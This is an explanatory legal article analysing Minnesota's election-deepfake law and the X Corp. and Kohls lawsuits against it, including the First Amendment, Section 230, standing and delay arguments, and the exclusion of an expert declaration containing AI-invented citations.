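# X Corp. v. Ellison: the challenge to Minnesota's election-deepfake law

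## The Minnesota law and the rules for challenging it

*X Corp. v. Ellison* is a federal lawsuit over a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread certain realistic fakes (deepfakes) to influence an election. X Corp., which runs Elon Musk's social network X, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on April 23, 2025, and the case went to Judge Laura Provinzino of the federal district court in Minnesota, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025). The company argues that the law violates the First Amendment and that a 1996 federal statute overrides it, Fortune reported that week.

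### What the law forbids

The law, section 609.771 of the Minnesota Statutes, took effect on August 1, 2023, and the legislature amended it in 2024. An invented case shows how its provisions work together. Dana Lind is running for the Minnesota Senate. Two weeks after absentee voting opens, a consultant to her opponent uses voice-cloning software to fake a recording of Lind telling a donor that she will close the county hospital, which she never said. The consultant posts the unlabelled clip on X with the caption "Remember this when you vote."

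The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, in its current text, defines a deepfake as a video, sound recording, photograph, electronic image or representation derived from one of these. The item must show speech or conduct that never happened so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it was real, and its production must have depended substantially on technical means rather than on someone's talent for impersonation. The clip of the cloned voice meets both requirements, but if the consultant had hired a mimic to say the same words, the recording would fall outside the law. The definition does not mention AI, so skilful conventional editing also counts.

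Section 609.771 has no exception for satire, but the realism condition excludes some satire. Provinzino had ruled in an earlier suit against the law, brought by a maker of parody videos and a state legislator. In her *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025), she read the definition as leaving out pure parody, which no reasonable person takes for fact.

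Section 609.771 does not define dissemination, the next element of the offence. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58*, the 2023 act that created the section, also made it a crime to spread sexual deepfakes. For that crime, it defined dissemination as distribution to one or more people other than the person depicted, or publication in any publicly available medium. If a court borrowed that definition, forwarding the Lind clip to one friend would be enough. The Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), a handout for the public, describes the offence as applying to anyone who "widely shares" a deepfake, but "widely" is not in the statute. A public post on X is dissemination under either reading.

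A person can also commit the crime by entering into "a contract or other agreement to disseminate" a deepfake. That would cover the opponent who pays the consultant to spread the clip, or an advertising agency that agrees to place it. The agreement alone is probably not a crime, because the remaining elements all describe the dissemination itself, including when it "takes place".

The person must also know that the item is a deepfake or act with reckless disregard about whether it is one. The consultant made the clip, so he knows. A neighbour who hears it, believes it and reposts it has committed no crime. A second neighbour who reads the replies calling it fake, suspects they are right and reposts it anyway risks conviction, because recklessness in criminal law usually means ignoring a known risk.

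The relevant consent is the depicted individual's consent to the dissemination of the deepfake, not to its making. Lind did not give that consent. The depicted individual need not be a candidate, so a faked endorsement by a popular singer would qualify.

The person must also disseminate the deepfake with the purpose of injuring a candidate or influencing the result of an election. The consultant's caption is good evidence of both purposes. The second is broad enough to cover a fake recording of a county clerk announcing the wrong polling day, which injures no particular candidate but is plainly meant to affect the result. The prosecution must prove the purpose of the person it charges, but not that the clip changed any votes. Purpose is much harder to prove against a platform that hosts other people's posts than against the consultant.

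Finally, the dissemination must occur either within 90 days before a party's nominating convention or after absentee voting has begun for a presidential nomination primary or a state or local primary or general election. The consultant posted two weeks into absentee voting, so this element is met.

### The 2024 amendment

The present wording differs from the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023) in several places.

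| | 2023 text | Text since the 2024 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows or reasonably should know that the item is a deepfake | Knows, or acts with reckless disregard about whether it is |
| Time | Within 90 days before an election | Within 90 days before a party nominating convention, or once absentee voting has started |
| Broadcasters | No exception | Exception where federal law requires a broadcaster or cable system to carry a candidate's deepfake |
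| Convicted state or local candidates | No loss of office | Loss of the nomination or office |
| Civil suits | Injunctions | Injunctions and other equitable relief |

The appeals court overlooked the change in the knowledge element. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026), writing for the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Minnesota, stated that the amendments "altered only the timing and penalty provisions." That is wrong, because in section 76 of the 2024 act the Minnesota Legislature also replaced "reasonably should know that" with the reckless-disregard wording. A committee of the Minnesota Senate (2024) had recommended the new words that March, and *Elections Policy Omnibus* (Erickson and Stangl, 2024), the Senate staff's summary of the act, describes the section as one that "changes the mental state required for the crime." Provinzino listed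 the change too, although later in the same order she mentioned only timing and penalties. The mistake probably made no difference to the appeal, since the new wording narrows the crime and could hardly have given anyone a new reason to fear it. But the change matters to a court deciding whether the law is constitutional, because under the 2023 text a jury could have convicted the first neighbour, who honestly believed the clip, for being careless.

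The legislature replaced the old time window, the 90 days before an election, with new ones. Both courts also described this change as an expansion, and Provinzino wrote that the new windows came in addition to the old one. The law now reaches further back into the nominating season but covers less of the time before election day. Absentee voting opens 46 days before most Minnesota elections, so if the consultant had posted his clip 60 days before the November vote, the 2023 text would have covered it, but the current text would not unless a nominating convention was near.

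### Penalties and enforcement

For a first offence, a court can impose a jail term of at most 90 days, a fine of at most $1,000, or the two together. If the offender intended to cause violence or bodily harm, the maximum rises to 364 days and $3,000. For a repeat offence within five years of an earlier conviction under the section, the maximum is five years and $10,000.

For politicians, losing office may be the heavier penalty. When a court convicts a candidate for state or local office, it must also declare the nomination or office forfeited, and the candidate cannot later be appointed to that office or certain others. The 2024 act tied the section to Minnesota's general forfeiture statute, which also applies when someone else commits the offence with the candidate's "knowledge, consent, or connivance". If Lind's opponent knew what the consultant was doing and the consultant was convicted,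 the opponent could lose the seat.

The law can also be enforced through an injunction, which may be sought by the attorney general, a county or city attorney, the person depicted, or a candidate whom the deepfake injures or is likely to injure. They can ask a court for one even before anything has appeared, against anyone "reasonably believed to be about to violate" the law. Lind could therefore sue without persuading a prosecutor to act. The section does not provide for damages.

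### The First Amendment ground

American free-speech law has no general exception for lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on falsely claiming military medals, and the leading opinion limited punishment to narrower categories of falsehood, such as fraud, perjury and defamation, where the lie does some specific legal harm. Courts are even warier of laws against political lies. Such laws let officials decide what is true during a campaign, and speakers who fear prosecution will withhold statements they are unsure of, including some that are true.

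The closest precedent is *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), in which the Eighth Circuit struck down an older Minnesota law against knowing or reckless falsehoods about ballot questions. The court applied strict scrutiny, the test for most laws that restrict speech because of its content. Under this test, the state must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it. A law is not narrowly tailored if a less restrictive measure would serve the same interest, and the court thought that opponents could answer the false claims instead. Lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024), who represent the parodist and the legislator, relied on the case in their brief.

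The central question is whether a reply works as well against a deepfake as it does against a spoken or written lie. Provinzino observed that a statement too implausible to believe in speech or print may persuade far more people as a deepfake. The consultant also made Lind appear to say the words herself, rather than only lying about her plans. That is close to defamation, which states may punish even in politics when the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Someone who reposts satire without its label would be a far better example for defending free speech than the consultant, who is a poor one. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez (2025) ruled for the challengers of a California election-deepfake law, but a California district court's decision does not bind a court in Minnesota.

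The choice of plaintiff matters less in a facial challenge, which asks the court to strike down the law for everyone. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) made such challenges harder to win. The Supreme Court was reviewing Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts, and it sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only the most prominent uses of each law. Under *Moody*, a court must first work out everyone and everything the law covers. It must then decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and it can strike down the law on its face only if those applications are substantial compared with the constitutional ones.

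For section 609.771, that means weighing reposted satire against cases like the Lind clip, or the robocall in Joe Biden's cloned voice that urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the 2024 primary. This weighing is slow work, and in June 2026, almost two years after *Moody*, the U.S. District Court (2026) hearing the Florida case refused summary judgment to both sides, citing the Supreme Court's analysis and genuine disputes of fact. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026), defending a different state law against Musk's AI company xAI, quoted *Moody*'s warning that the decision to bring a facial challenge "comes at a cost." A plaintiff can avoid that burden by challenging a law only as applied to its own conduct, but a win then protects only that conduct.

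### The Section 230 ground

X Corp.'s other argument is that Section 230 preempts the Minnesota law, meaning that the state law must give way because it conflicts with federal law. This argument does not depend on the value of the speech. Section 230 is the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Under subsection (c)(1), no court may treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Subsection (e)(3) lets states enforce laws consistent with Section 230 but bars claims and liability under state or local laws that are inconsistent with it.

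If Minnesota charged X over the Lind clip, X would reply that the recording came from the consultant and that the state was punishing the company for publishing it. The consultant could not make that argument, since he supplied the content himself. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made the same distinction in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), saying that both state and federal governments can regulate the individuals who create and spread deepfakes, but only the federal government can regulate the platforms. X would keep its Section 230 protection even if Lind had reported the clip and X had left it up, because courts have long applied the statute to services that knew of the offending post.

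Section 609.771 is a criminal law, but Section 230's exception for criminal laws covers only federal ones. Subsection (e)(1) preserves the enforcement of federal laws on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children, along with "any other Federal criminal statute". Minnesota's law therefore falls under (e)(3), whose bar on "liability" is not limited to civil cases. Congress evidently understood the provision this way, because in 2018 it added an exception for certain state prosecutions over sex trafficking, which would have been unnecessary if state criminal law had already been exempt.

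Minnesota's legislators knew about the conflict with Section 230 when they passed section 609.771 in 2023. In the same act, they gave interactive computer services immunity from the crime of spreading sexual deepfakes and added a clause preserving Section 230 to the matching civil claim. They included neither provision in section 609.771. The omission supports reading the election law to cover platforms, but Section 230 applies whether or not a state law mentions it.

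### Suing before anyone is charged

X Corp., the parodist and the legislator all brought pre-enforcement challenges, suing without waiting to be prosecuted. Each plaintiff must first establish standing, meaning a real or imminent injury that the defendant causes and the court can remedy. The leading case, *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), also concerned campaign falsehoods. Ohio made certain false campaign statements illegal, and an anti-abortion group wanted to repeat criticisms of an Ohio congressman that he had called false. The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit go ahead. According to SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the group had pleaded specific statements it intended to make in future elections, the Ohio law arguably prohibited them, and the group had already faced a complaint.

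The plaintiff must intend to do something "arguably affected with a constitutional interest" that the statute forbids, and must face a credible threat of prosecution for it. The word "arguably" makes the test easier to meet, since plaintiffs don't have to admit that they plan to break the law. Provinzino called the inquiry "forgiving". She gave no weight to a county attorney's declaration that he had no present intention to enforce the law, because he could not point to an official policy against enforcement or a long history of disuse.

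The standing test is awkward for challengers to section 609.771, though. A satirist who labels every clip is outside the law, so to gain standing she must say that she intends to post fakes a reasonable person could believe and hopes to influence an election with them. Few people want to say that in a court filing, and a company that presents itself as a neutral host is especially unlikely to want to.

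A case can take years, and an election may pass before it ends, so challengers often ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the case proceeds. At that stage, Colloton wrote, a plaintiff must make a "clear showing" that it is likely to establish standing. It must also show that it is likely to win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest.

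In free-speech cases, the plaintiff's likelihood of winning often determines whether a court grants a preliminary injunction, because the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable. But a plaintiff who waits a long time to seek an injunction can lose that advantage, because the delay casts doubt on the urgency. The legislator in the earlier Minnesota suit had waited more than sixteen months.

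## Kohls v. Ellison: the parodist and the legislator

The earlier suit arose from one video by Christopher Kohls, who makes conservative political videos for a living under the name Mr Reagan. On July 26, 2024, days after Joe Biden left the presidential race, Kohls posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs Christopher Kohls & Mary Franson’s Verified Complaint* (2024) gives the script, in which an AI imitation of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and says that Biden taught her to hide her incompetence. Kohls intercut these lines with clips of her real speeches, including one in which she mistakenly praised an American alliance with North Korea. The YouTube title ended with "PARODY", and a note disclosed that sound or visuals were heavily edited or digitally generated.

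Elon Musk then posted the video on X with the comment "This is amazing" and no sign that it was a parody. His post drew more than 100 million views. Mary Franson, a Republican in the Minnesota House of Representatives, reposted it on July 27 to about 14,700 followers, also without a label. She knew that Harris had not spoken the words, and she wanted to hurt Harris's candidacy.

Several prominent people treated the video as a serious deception. Governor Gavin Newsom of California promised to sign a bill making such videos illegal. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota complained that leaving Musk's post unlabelled would break X's rules, and the co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen predicted that most people would believe the video was real. These reactions later helped the plaintiffs, who needed to show that a reasonable person might be fooled.

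Kohls challenged California's new laws that September and came across Minnesota's law while researching the case. On September 27, he and Franson sued Ellison and Chad Larson, the attorney for the county where Franson lives. They claimed section 609.771 violated the First Amendment, both on its face and as applied to them, and was unconstitutionally vague. They asked for a preliminary injunction on October 11.

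The suit put both sides in an awkward position. Kohls called his video obviously far-fetched, but to have standing he had to argue that a reasonable person might believe it. His lawyers cited Newsom as an example, writing that he "gives the outward appearance of being reasonable". Ellison argued that nobody would believe the video, although the law he was defending was aimed at convincing fakes.

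### The January 2025 ruling

Judge Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied the injunction on January 10, 2025, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. She concluded that Kohls's video was pure parody because of the word "PARODY" and the note about editing, and she read the statute as not covering pure parody. His other videos in evidence carried similar labels. Nothing in the record showed that he had ever posted anything the law covered, so he lacked standing.

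Franson had shared the Harris video and a picture of Governor Tim Walz waving so hard that his arms flew off. Provinzino was "quite confident" that no reasonable person would believe the picture, but she thought the video was a closer call without its label. The state said the video was too implausible to fool anyone, but its own expert, misinformation researcher Jevin West of the University of Washington, had written that people often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real. Provinzino found that the law arguably covered Franson's repost of the video. That gave Franson standing, and one plaintiff with standing was enough for the suit to continue.

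Franson still lost the motion because her delay undercut her claim of urgency. Provinzino measured the delay at more than sixteen months, from May 26, 2023, when Walz signed the bill, to the motion of October 11, 2024. She cited cases in which courts had refused injunctions after eight, eleven and twelve months, and the eleven-month case also involved the First Amendment. Time spent gathering evidence can excuse a delay, but Franson did not claim to have needed it. She said she had not known how broad the law was until July 29, 2024, when she saw a post on X about it. Provinzino gave this little credit because Franson had voted for the law.

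Provinzino also used the vote to support her second reason for finding no irreparable harm, that Franson had partly inflicted the harm on herself. This is the least persuasive part of the order, because voting for a package is weak evidence that a legislator accepts every part of it. The bill also banned sexual deepfakes, which Franson wanted to ban, and only one legislator in either chamber voted against the final version. She had earlier supported a failed amendment to take most still images out of the election provision, and she opposed the 2024 changes. The appeals court later cited her vote only to show that she had known about the law, and did not adopt the argument about self-inflicted harm.

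### The expert who cited invented studies

Ellison had filed expert declarations from West and from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who directs the university's Social Media Lab. He offered them partly to show that replying to a deepfake does not reliably undo its effect, which bears on narrow tailoring.

Hancock cited a 2023 article, "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior". The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that it did not exist, according to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*. Hancock then admitted that a second article was also fictitious and that he had named the wrong authors for a third. He had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft the declaration and had not checked the citations it made up.

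Ellison's office said it had not known and asked to file a corrected version. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) objected that the correction came 26 days late and that Hancock's explanation only gave the court more reason to exclude him. Provinzino declined to consider either version in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*, issued the same day as the injunction ruling. She accepted that the mistake was innocent, but Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She noted that he normally checked the citations in his academic articles with reference software and had skipped that step here. She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified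 its output. A federal court in Washington State used nearly the same words about another expert's invented citations, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026).

Provinzino admitted West's declaration. The plaintiffs had argued that it contradicted his 2020 book, which they said rejected the regulation of misinformation. She found that they had quoted the book selectively, because later in the same paragraph West and his co-author wrote that a democracy's need for reliable information could justify regulating social media.

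Excluding Hancock's testimony did not change the outcome, because both experts mainly addressed the constitutional merits, which Provinzino did not reach. She excluded it only for the injunction motion, so the state can still try to build a better record on whether replies to deepfakes work.

### The appeal

Kohls and Franson appealed in February 2025. A three-judge panel of the Eighth Circuit affirmed the ruling on February 9, 2026, in an opinion by Colloton.

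Colloton agreed that labelled parodies "are not deep fakes under the statute", so Kohls faced no threat from it. Kohls also said that he posted some videos without labels. He had reposted the Harris video on X without one on July 30, 2024, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Opening Brief of Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson* (2025). His lawyers explained that they had not put this in evidence earlier because the state had never argued that a label mattered. The state had even argued that requiring labels would not solve the problem. The panel limited him to the existing record, which contained no unlabelled posts.

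The plaintiffs answered in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), which asked all the active judges of the Eighth Circuit to reconsider the case. They pointed out that "PARODY" appeared in the title on YouTube and nowhere in the video. They argued that the statute's test is how realistic the recording is, and that a caption beside it does not make the voice less realistic. The obvious reply is that the test also depends on what a reasonable person would believe, which a caption can change.

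The legislative history does not settle the matter. The bill's House sponsor defended covering still images by citing fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, apparently ones whose creator had openly said he was making them. That suggests the sponsor did not think a disclosure would take a fake outside the law. But the Senate sponsor said the bill was not aimed at lampooning candidates. The opening brief claimed that the legislature had considered and rejected an exception for parody, but the complaint shows that that exception applied only to the provisions on sexual deepfakes.

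Both readings are reasonable, which is a problem for the panel's ruling on standing. Colloton asked only whether the law *arguably* covered Franson's repost, as the standing test requires, but for Kohls he decided what the statute actually covers. The petition traced the stricter approach to *Christian Action League v. Freeman*, a 2022 decision by a divided Eighth Circuit panel, and listed six other federal appeals courts that ask only whether coverage is arguable. The plaintiffs had the better argument on this point. The ruling also gives satirists less protection than it may seem to, because Minnesota's courts, which would hear any prosecution, do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state law.

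Kohls's second theory of injury was that, even if he was safe, the law would discourage others from sharing his videos and so reduce his income. Provinzino had not addressed this. Colloton accepted that a plaintiff can sometimes rely on the predictable reactions of third parties, but Kohls had no evidence that anyone had declined to share the video or that he had lost money. The evidence showed more than 240,000 reposts. Franson came closer when she swore that other Republicans were posting less because of the law, but she did not say that any of them had held back one of Kohls's videos.

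**The 2024 amendment.** Franson argued that her sixteen months should be counted as about three, because the amended law took effect only in July 2024. Colloton replied that the basic prohibition had been in place since 2023. Franson also said there were no federal elections in 2023 for her to post about. But Minnesota held state and local elections that year, and when she described her habit of sharing doctored videos of politicians, she did not limit it to federal races.

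Two parts of this answer are weaker than the rest. Colloton relied on a finding that Franson had shared material the law would arguably cover "as early as 2021", but the example in the complaint was a picture of an imaginary Lego set of the January 6 riot at the Capitol, which does not realistically depict anyone's conduct. Franson also separately challenged the penalty of losing office, which the amendment added. She could not have sued over that penalty in 2023, because it did not exist, so the sixteen-month count makes sense for her challenge to the prohibition itself but much less for her challenge to the penalty.

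Franson's broadest argument was that delay cannot defeat a First Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm. Colloton answered that the cases behind that rule did not involve a late request. In *Benisek v. Lamone* (2018), the Supreme Court had required reasonable diligence from plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction, even when they alleged First Amendment violations.

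The petition offered a narrower rule, under which delay counts only when it has made the harm impossible to prevent or undo. The plaintiffs took this from *Ng v. Board of Regents* (2023), in which a gymnast sued to restore the University of Minnesota's men's team after most of the coaches and other gymnasts had already left. They wrote that a ban on criticising the government would do as much irreparable harm in its tenth year as in its first. They also cited *281 Care Committee*, where the plaintiffs sued four years after an amendment to the law, but that case ended in a permanent injunction and the appeals court never discussed delay. Their opening brief had a more useful precedent in *Iowa Right to Life Committee v. Williams* (1999), which Colloton did not discuss. In that case, the Eighth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction in a suit filed two years after the law's enactment.

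The plaintiffs are right that a continuing threat to speech does not end because someone sues late, but the panel treated the delay as evidence of how urgently Franson needed protection before a final judgment. It reviewed Provinzino's decision only for abuse of discretion, so another judge could probably have granted the injunction without being reversed on this ground. The plaintiffs had also weakened their claim of urgency by agreeing to stay the trial court case during the appeal. Colloton observed that the case could likely have moved towards a final decision in that year. The plaintiffs' lawyer said at argument that they wanted guidance on the constitutional questions, and Colloton replied that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" it does not need to give.

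Ellison used the argument about delay again in July 2026, when Musk's company xAI sought an emergency order against a different state law just before it took effect. The judge denied the request, according to *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### What remains for the trial judge

The panel left Provinzino free to consider new evidence about Kohls's standing, and his unlabelled repost is an obvious piece of evidence to consider first. If he establishes standing, she can decide his constitutional claims. If Franson wins her case, Provinzino can grant her a permanent injunction despite the delay, because Franson will no longer have to show why she could not wait for the judgment.

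The plaintiffs petitioned for rehearing on March 9, 2026, and the Eighth Circuit denied the petition. The case is now on hold for possible coordination with X Corp.'s suit, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's page on the litigation. No later ruling in the case had been found by early December 2026.

In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit did grant relief from a different Minnesota law, on election misinformation. It reversed a judge's refusal to grant a preliminary injunction to the Minnesota Voters Alliance, a conservative group, according to Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026). The ruling exempts only that group from the law and does not affect section 609.771.

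Each of the two suits over section 609.771 has now been delayed by the other. internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reported that the court had put X Corp.'s constitutional claims on hold because of the appeal in *Kohls*. The appeal then ended without a ruling on the First Amendment.

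## X Corp. v. Ellison: the platform's suit

X Corp. sued on April 23, 2025, the same day that Kohls and Franson filed their opening brief in the Eighth Circuit. PacerMonitor's (2025) docket lists a complaint of more than thirty pages with ten exhibits, a jury demand and a single defendant, Ellison. The court first assigned the case, No. 25-cv-1649, to Judge Jerry Blackwell and later reassigned it to Provinzino, who was already handling *Kohls*.

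### The complaint

X Corp. asked the court to declare that section 609.771 violates the First Amendment and Minnesota's constitution, is impermissibly vague and conflicts with Section 230, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). It also asked for a permanent injunction.

The state constitutional claim adds the least to X Corp.'s case. Under *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1984), a federal court generally cannot order state officials to obey their own state's law, so Judge Provinzino probably could not grant an injunction on this claim even if she agreed with it.

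X Corp. argued under the First Amendment that American courts have long protected criticism of politicians, even when it is false, and have distrusted official attempts to regulate it. MediaPost's *Musk's X Corp. Sues Minnesota Over Deep Fake Law* quotes the company contrasting "authoritative selection" with a "multitude of tongues". Both phrases come from a 1943 opinion by Judge Learned Hand that the Supreme Court later quoted in its leading case on libelling public officials. X Corp. also claimed that the law violates its own rights by replacing platforms' judgments about what to carry with the state's. *Moody* gives that claim some support, because the Supreme Court said in that case that a platform's choices about what to include in a feed can be protected expression. But by its own account, X Corp. makes few such choices about deepfakes and leaves most of the work of dealing with them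 to its users.

The company's main argument concerned incentives. If X leaves up a post that turns out to be illegal, a prosecutor can charge it, and officials, candidates or the person depicted can sue it. If X removes a lawful post, nobody can do either. In a passage that the Star Tribune quoted, X Corp. wrote that "there is no penalty for erring on the side of too much censorship." (Its public statement had this backwards, complaining that platforms would be "criminally liable for censoring such speech".)

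Suppose X's reviewers look at a hundred realistic clips in the last week of a campaign and give each a one-in-ten chance of being illegal. Deleting them all would remove about ninety lawful posts but create no legal liability for X. Leaving them all up would risk liability for about ten, so a cautious lawyer would tell X to delete everything.

The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles had made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court struck the ordinance down because booksellers would sell only books they had inspected, and the public would lose lawful books along with obscene ones. But that ordinance failed because it did not require knowledge, while section 609.771 requires knowledge or recklessness, plus an intent to injure a candidate or influence an election. A platform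 that leaves a clip up because it honestly cannot tell whether it is fake has little to fear if courts apply those requirements strictly. X Corp.'s argument about incentives is therefore strongest if the requirements are easy to satisfy or allege, and that question later decided its motion.

X Corp. argued that the statute was too vague for platforms to understand what it permits, and that they would resort to "blanket censorship". The Fourteenth Amendment requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid and to limit arbitrary enforcement. Courts routinely apply "reasonable person" tests, so that phrase alone is unlikely to invalidate the law. The Harris video is better evidence for X Corp., because a moderator at X would have had to choose between the view of California's governor, who treated it as a serious deception, and that of Minnesota's attorney general, who argued that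 it could fool nobody.

X Corp. also argued that the law is unnecessary because the platform has its own safeguards. The main one is Community Notes, which lets users write corrections and displays those that contributors with differing views rate as helpful. The company also cited its "Authenticity Policy" and its chatbot, Grok, according to Karnowski (2025), in *Elon Musk defends political deepfakes on X in latest free speech battle*. But Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, had publicly criticised X in 2024 after Grok gave users false information about ballot deadlines.

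Community Notes matter to the narrow-tailoring question because they are an organised form of counterspeech, which the Eighth Circuit preferred to punishment in *281 Care Committee*. Whether they work quickly enough is a factual question. A note does little for someone who saw the clip and voted before the note appeared.

A note can also both hurt and help X's legal position. X can learn from it that a clip is fake, which makes ignorance harder to claim. But if X displays the note prominently, a reasonable viewer may no longer believe the clip, and Provinzino had already treated Kohls's videos as outside the law because they were labeled.

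X's written rules forbid deceptive "inauthentic content", including AI fabrications of real people, but X does not act when it cannot "reliably determine" whether altered media is misleading, according to Yona, in *X Sues Minnesota To Block Enforcement of Deepfake Election Misinformation Law*. X therefore leaves doubtful posts up by default, and its lawyers feared that the law would make it remove them by default instead.

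### The responses of the law's author and a law professor

State senator Erin Maye Quade, the Democrat who wrote the law, replied that it has "very, very narrow criteria". In LegalReader's *Elon Musk's X Sues Minnesota Over 2023 Deepfake Law* (2025), she says a picture of Governor Walz with his arms spinning around his body would be legal because anyone would see that it was fake. Provinzino had reached the same conclusion about such a picture in *Kohls*.

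Maye Quade described the law as slightly narrower than it is. She spoke of intent both to injure a candidate and to influence an election, but the statute requires only one of the two. Her reply is still a fair answer to X Corp.'s warning that the law would criminalise "humor", because most jokes fall outside a definition that depends on realism. It is a weaker answer to the First Amendment claim, because a law that covers little speech can still fail strict scrutiny if that speech is protected and a less restrictive measure would work.

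She was blunter about Musk, saying that "Minnesota's law prevents him from spreading deepfakes" meant to harm candidates. That remark helps X Corp. more than she probably intended, because it shows that a leading supporter of the law expects it to restrain the company's owner. It is not evidence that anyone would prosecute the company for hosting other people's posts.

Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota professor, thought X Corp. had a strong case and told Karnowski, "I'm almost positive that this will be struck down." He argued that the state had criminalised a whole category of false political speech when it could have targeted only defamation or fraud. He also accepted the argument about over-removal. He suggested to MPR News that a duty to disclose deepfakes would be easier to defend. Even that duty might fail for satire. The California judge who struck down a different deepfake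 law in August 2025 wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke", as quoted in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* by the internet-law professor Eric Goldman.

Rozenshtein made a prediction about the merits but did not discuss whether X Corp. could get a court to reach them. He also said that a ruling for X Corp. would strike the law down for everyone. That became less certain after *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people who are not parties to the lawsuit.

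### The July 2025 order

On July 3, 2025, the court stayed the constitutional claims until the Eighth Circuit decided *Kohls*, but it let the Section 230 claim proceed because nobody had raised that issue in the earlier suit. According to internetcases, the court invited both sides to move for judgment on the pleadings within 30 days and warned that it would otherwise stay the whole case.

Dividing the work this way was sensible because whether Section 230 preempts the Minnesota law is mostly a legal question, and courts prefer to decide a case on statutory grounds when that lets them avoid a constitutional ruling. If X Corp. had won on preemption, it might not have needed its First Amendment claim.

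X Corp. moved for judgment on the pleadings in August. That required showing that it would win even if the court accepted the other side's version of every disputed fact. X could meet that burden much more easily on the meaning of Section 230 than on standing, because standing depended on how X handles deepfakes, and the company had only its written allegations about that.

### The December 2025 ruling

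Provinzino ruled on December 2, 2025, that X Corp. had not shown standing to bring the Section 230 claim. She therefore did not decide whether federal law preempts section 609.771.

Press accounts of the result differ. Law360 reported that the judge denied X Corp.'s request for a favourable ruling, while MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that she threw out the Section 230 claim. Both can be right, because a federal court must dismiss a claim that the plaintiff has no standing to bring. FindLaw reported that she dismissed a Fourteenth Amendment claim, but this is probably a mistake. The July order had put the constitutional claims on hold, and the article also describes preemption backwards, with the state law overriding Section 230. A dismissal for lack of standing does not decide the merits of a claim, so X Corp. could try again with better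 allegations.

Provinzino first considered whether X Corp. spreads deepfakes knowingly or recklessly. X Corp. had mentioned its own detection technology and its "partnerships with third parties", but had not alleged that either had ever alerted it to a deepfake. Plainly irritated by the lack of detail, she added "(whatever that is)" after the first and "(whoever those are)" after the second. Without an example, she could not conclude that X Corp. does so.

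This gap should be the easiest to fill. X Corp. could identify a post that a campaign had reported as fake and that the company had left up. Without a past example, it could explain what its staff would do if a campaign reported such a post during the next election. X could plausibly learn of a disputed clip, since Senator Klobuchar had complained publicly about Musk's repost of the Harris video.

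Intent was a bigger obstacle because X Corp. had not alleged that it leaves deepfakes up to hurt a candidate or change an election result. Its lawyer "admitted as much at oral argument", Provinzino wrote. She described the company as "agnostic about a user's motivation" and as playing a "backseat role", leaving users to correct deceptive posts through notes and replies. X's terms of service also state that the company does not endorse what users post. X Corp. had made its allegations to show that the law was unnecessary, but they were also evidence that the law did not apply to it.

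The third step concerned the statute's ban on agreements to disseminate a deepfake. Every user accepts X's terms of service, which let the company distribute what the user posts. Provinzino answered that neither X nor its users enter into those terms to spread deepfakes.

She was surely right. If a general hosting agreement were enough, every email provider and web host would have agreed to disseminate whatever its customers later sent. Paid promotion is a closer case. X resumed accepting political advertising in the United States in 2023, and if the consultant paid X to show the Lind clip to voters in Lind's district, X would have agreed to distribute that particular clip, separately from its terms of service. X would still need the required mental state.

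### Whether the ruling keeps X safe

Under Provinzino's reasoning, a platform that does not care why its users post deepfakes does not commit the crime, so it has no injury and gets no ruling on preemption. That result protects X Corp. less than the judgment it asked for would have.

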